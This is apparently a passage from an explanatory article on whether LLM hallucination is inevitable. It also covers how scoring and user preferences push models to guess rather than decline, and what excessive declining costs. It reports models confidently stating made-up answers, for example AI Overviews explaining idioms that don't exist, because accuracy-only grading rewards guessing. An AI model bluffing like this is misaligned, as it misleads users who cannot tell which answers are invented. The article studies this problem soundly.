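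### Whether hallucination is inevitable

It would be unreasonable to criticise a model for hallucinating if no model could avoid it, and several papers claim to prove that none can. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) sets out two such proofs.

The first uses a method known as diagonalisation. Put all possible models in a numbered list, and all possible questions in another. Then define the "true" answer to question 1 as something other than what model 1 answers, the true answer to question 2 as something other than what model 2 answers, and so on. Every model is now wrong about at least one question. (The paper also claims that every model is wrong about infinitely many, but the numbering in its printed proof returns to each model only once. A list that keeps coming back to every model would repair it.)

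The proof is valid as mathematics but has little to do with errors about telescopes or court cases. It defines a "truth" specifically to disagree with the models, then counts any output that differs from it as a hallucination, including "I don't know."

The second proof uses a real problem: whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program. If a model were wrong about only a finite number of programs, adding a table of corrections would produce that impossible procedure, so the model must be wrong about infinitely many. But the model in this proof can only answer yes or no. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that a model could instead decline, writing that "refusing to answer reveals incompleteness", which is a different fault from stating a falsehood.

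Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for models straight out of pretraining, which have to imitate their training text. They say anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and having it respond "I don't know" to everything else.

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, works out what remains of the impossibility once a system may abstain. A system can trivially avoid errors by declining every question, so Imamura asks how many questions it can answer without ever being wrong. In some areas of mathematics there is a strict limit. For example, no program can answer "yes" to every statement that a standard theory of arithmetic can prove, answer "no" to every statement the theory can disprove, and also give some reply, even if only "I don't know", to every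 other statement.

A program could search for a proof and a disproof at the same time, and it would eventually find one if either existed. But for some statements neither exists, so the search would go on forever, and the program has no general way to determine when to stop and abstain. If it stops early, it will miss some statements it could have settled. In simpler areas, such as arithmetic with addition only, a program can settle every statement.

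Imamura stresses that his theorem doesn't predict how often real models hallucinate. None of the famous failures involved a problem of this kind. Anyone could look up who first photographed a planet outside the solar system, or whether a court decision existed, so the proofs don't excuse those errors. But the system with a database and a calculator would be a poor assistant, and a model that answers open-ended questions will sometimes misjudge what it knows. Developers can make errors rarer by having models answer less, but they have to decide how much less.

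### The price of declining

With the consistency check, GPT-5 gave 30 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions, but also 7 fewer right ones. Gemini 3 Pro had the worst ratio, with 19 fewer wrong answers and 10 fewer right ones. Even for Gemini, the check is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. The check also takes more computing, since the model has to answer twice and then compare the answers.

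Cruder methods make models withhold far more correct answers. When forced to answer, the small models in Moon's study got between 35% and 61% of the questions right. The added line made them decline 91% of the time, so on average they must have declined at least about a quarter of all the questions despite being able to answer them correctly. Moon also tried deciding outside the model whether to give an answer, by asking the model if its answer was right and adjusting its reply using questions with known answers. This beat the added line at a threshold of 50%. But when Moon made the adjustment on one set of questions and applied it to another, it did worse than the added line at a threshold of 75%.

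Users may not want a more careful model. Imamura cites experiments by Nirman, Weizman and Azaria in which many people preferred falsehoods, stated confidently or without a warning, to an admission of ignorance. He also mentions research suggesting that people's ratings can favour agreeable or well-written answers over true ones. If developers train on such ratings, or lose customers to a rival whose model always answers, better tests will not fully remove the incentive to guess. People might choose differently after losing money or a court case because of a made-up answer, but most never find out which answers were made up.

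The proposed scoring also simplifies how people ordinarily use models. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, and that dividing answers into right, wrong and abstained ignores hedges such as "I would guess". Applying one threshold to a long answer is also a problem. If each of 20 independent claims in a biography is 95% likely to be true, the biography has only a 36% chance of being free of errors. A rule requiring 75% confidence in the complete answer would make the model decline to write the biography, when leaving out the doubtful claims would be more useful.

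Such a rule is still needed when a model can search the web. Search can let a model answer many questions it would otherwise have to guess at, but Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails. Google's AI Overviews guessed in this way when they explained idioms that didn't exist.

Leaderboards probably don't have to change before developers can reduce guessing. OpenAI trained GPT-5 mini to decline most SimpleQA questions while accuracy was still the usual headline figure, and Google has since released a large model that rarely guesses. Developers can penalise errors in their own training whether or not public tests do. Accuracy-only tests discourage this by making cautious models look less capable, but companies still decide how much caution to give up for a higher score.
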